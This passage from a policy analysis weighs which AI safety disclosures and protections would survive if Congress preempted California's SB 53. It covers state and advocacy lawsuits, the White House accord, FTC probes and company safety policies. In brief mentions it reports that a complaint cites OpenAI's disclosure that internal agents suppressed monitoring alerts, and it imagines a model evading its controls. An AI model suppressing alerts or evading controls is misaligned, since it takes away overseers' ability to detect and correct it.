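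States without frontier laws can sue too. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging deceptive practices, negligence, misrepresentation and public nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reported that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure. The case concerns ChatGPT rather than escapes during testing. Congress would find it hard to stop such suits without also stopping states from policing ordinary fraud.

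Four advocacy groups have asked for much more than Bonta has. On 12 November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law, and LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that they want to halt further development. If they won, the ruling would delay developers far more than anything in the frontier laws. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that staff time and money an organisation diverts to fight an unlawful practice can count as such a loss. That gives the groups a way to bring the case, but persuading a judge to halt development across the industry would be harder.

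Preempting state AI laws wouldn't change federal securities law, which requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose risks that matter to investors. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors in its filing to sell shares that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. But that disclosure is much less specific than test results for a particular model.

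OpenAI also made binding promises to California when it restructured in 2025. It signed an agreement with Attorney General Rob Bonta that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The agreement binds only OpenAI. The company could argue that a broad enough moratorium covers it too, but the airline case suggests that OpenAI's position would be weaker than that of a company challenging a statute, because OpenAI accepted the terms itself.

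### Voluntary review and the White House accord

Existing federal arrangements would replace little of SB 53. The executive order of June 2026 lets developers decide whether to submit a frontier model for federal review. They may still feel pressure to agree, since the government is a large customer and restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos the same month. A review need not delay a release if it runs alongside launch preparations. The public gains nothing from the review unless someone publishes the findings.

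On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord goes further than SB 53, which requires no audit, but it has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). A signatory that never hires an auditor would face no legal penalty under the accord, whereas from 2028 Illinois could seek up to $1 million for the same failure.

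Federal law can also give a published promise some legal force. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls and no auditor had, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat the statement as deceptive. The FTC was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). The federal ban on deception would cover much of what SB 53 says about false statements, even if Congress also blocked state consumer protection suits, but it wouldn't require a company to promise anything.

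### How long company policies last

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause development is the clearest case of a company taking back a promise. But Anthropic built its revised policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, April 2026), so it gave up that restraint while continuing to tell the public about risks.

The earlier cost figures help explain that choice. If delaying a new model costs Anthropic about $3.2 million a day, a two-week pause costs about $45 million. Complying with SB 53 for a full year costs $16.5 million, even on the high estimate. Competition therefore pressures labs to drop promises to wait long before promises to publish.

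Some disclosure has increased without a law requiring it. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for announcing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reported. This promise goes further than SB 53 requires, since a Cal OES official had already said that the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

But the lawsuit gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to regret such openness. The Associated Press reported that the complaint cites the company's October disclosure that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, as well as its later research on how hard capable models are to supervise. A company that had found the same problems and kept quiet would have given the state less evidence. A legal duty to report would make the quiet company disclose them too, so being open would be less of a disadvantage.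 Without that duty, each lab deciding what to disclose has to consider the advantage its competitors could gain by staying silent.

### Which disclosures would continue

The table assumes that Congress removes SB 53 and puts nothing in its place, and that the developer sells its models in Europe.

| SB 53 duty | What would still require it | What would be missing | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
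| Publish a safety framework | EU code requires one for regulators | The full public text | Continues, perhaps in less detail |
| Follow the framework | EU code; laws against deception | SB 53's own penalty | Mostly continues |
| Publish a release report | EU code requires a model report for regulators | Public results on the day of a US release | Continues at most labs, sometimes late |
| Summarise internal-use risks for the state | Little | Regular reports on unreleased models | **Might lapse** |
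| Report critical safety incidents | EU law and code | Notice to an American state | Continues in Europe; **might lapse** in California |
| Protect whistleblowers | California's general labour law | Cover for dangers that break no law | Partly continues |
| Make no false statements about risk | State and federal laws against deception | Little | Continues |

Of the public documents, the system card is probably the one labs would be most likely to keep publishing without the state laws. Labs published system cards before SB 53, business customers read them, and a lab writing a European model report has already done most of the work a card requires. Prompt publication is less certain, because the European code would not stop a developer from publishing its card weeks after a US release, as xAI did with Grok 4.

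Internal-use summaries are the most likely to disappear. No major developer was publishing such assessments in July 2025, so labs have no earlier practice to return to, and customers have little reason to ask about a model they can't buy. Ending the summaries would save a lab some money but probably wouldn't speed it up.

Whistleblower protection would weaken if Congress preempted all of SB 53. California's general labour law protects employees who report a breach of a statute or regulation. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a serious danger even if no rule has been broken. Without it, an engineer who saw a model evade its controls would first have to work out which law that violated, and fewer laws would be in force. Most of the federal proposals would probably leave this part of SB 53 in place, though.
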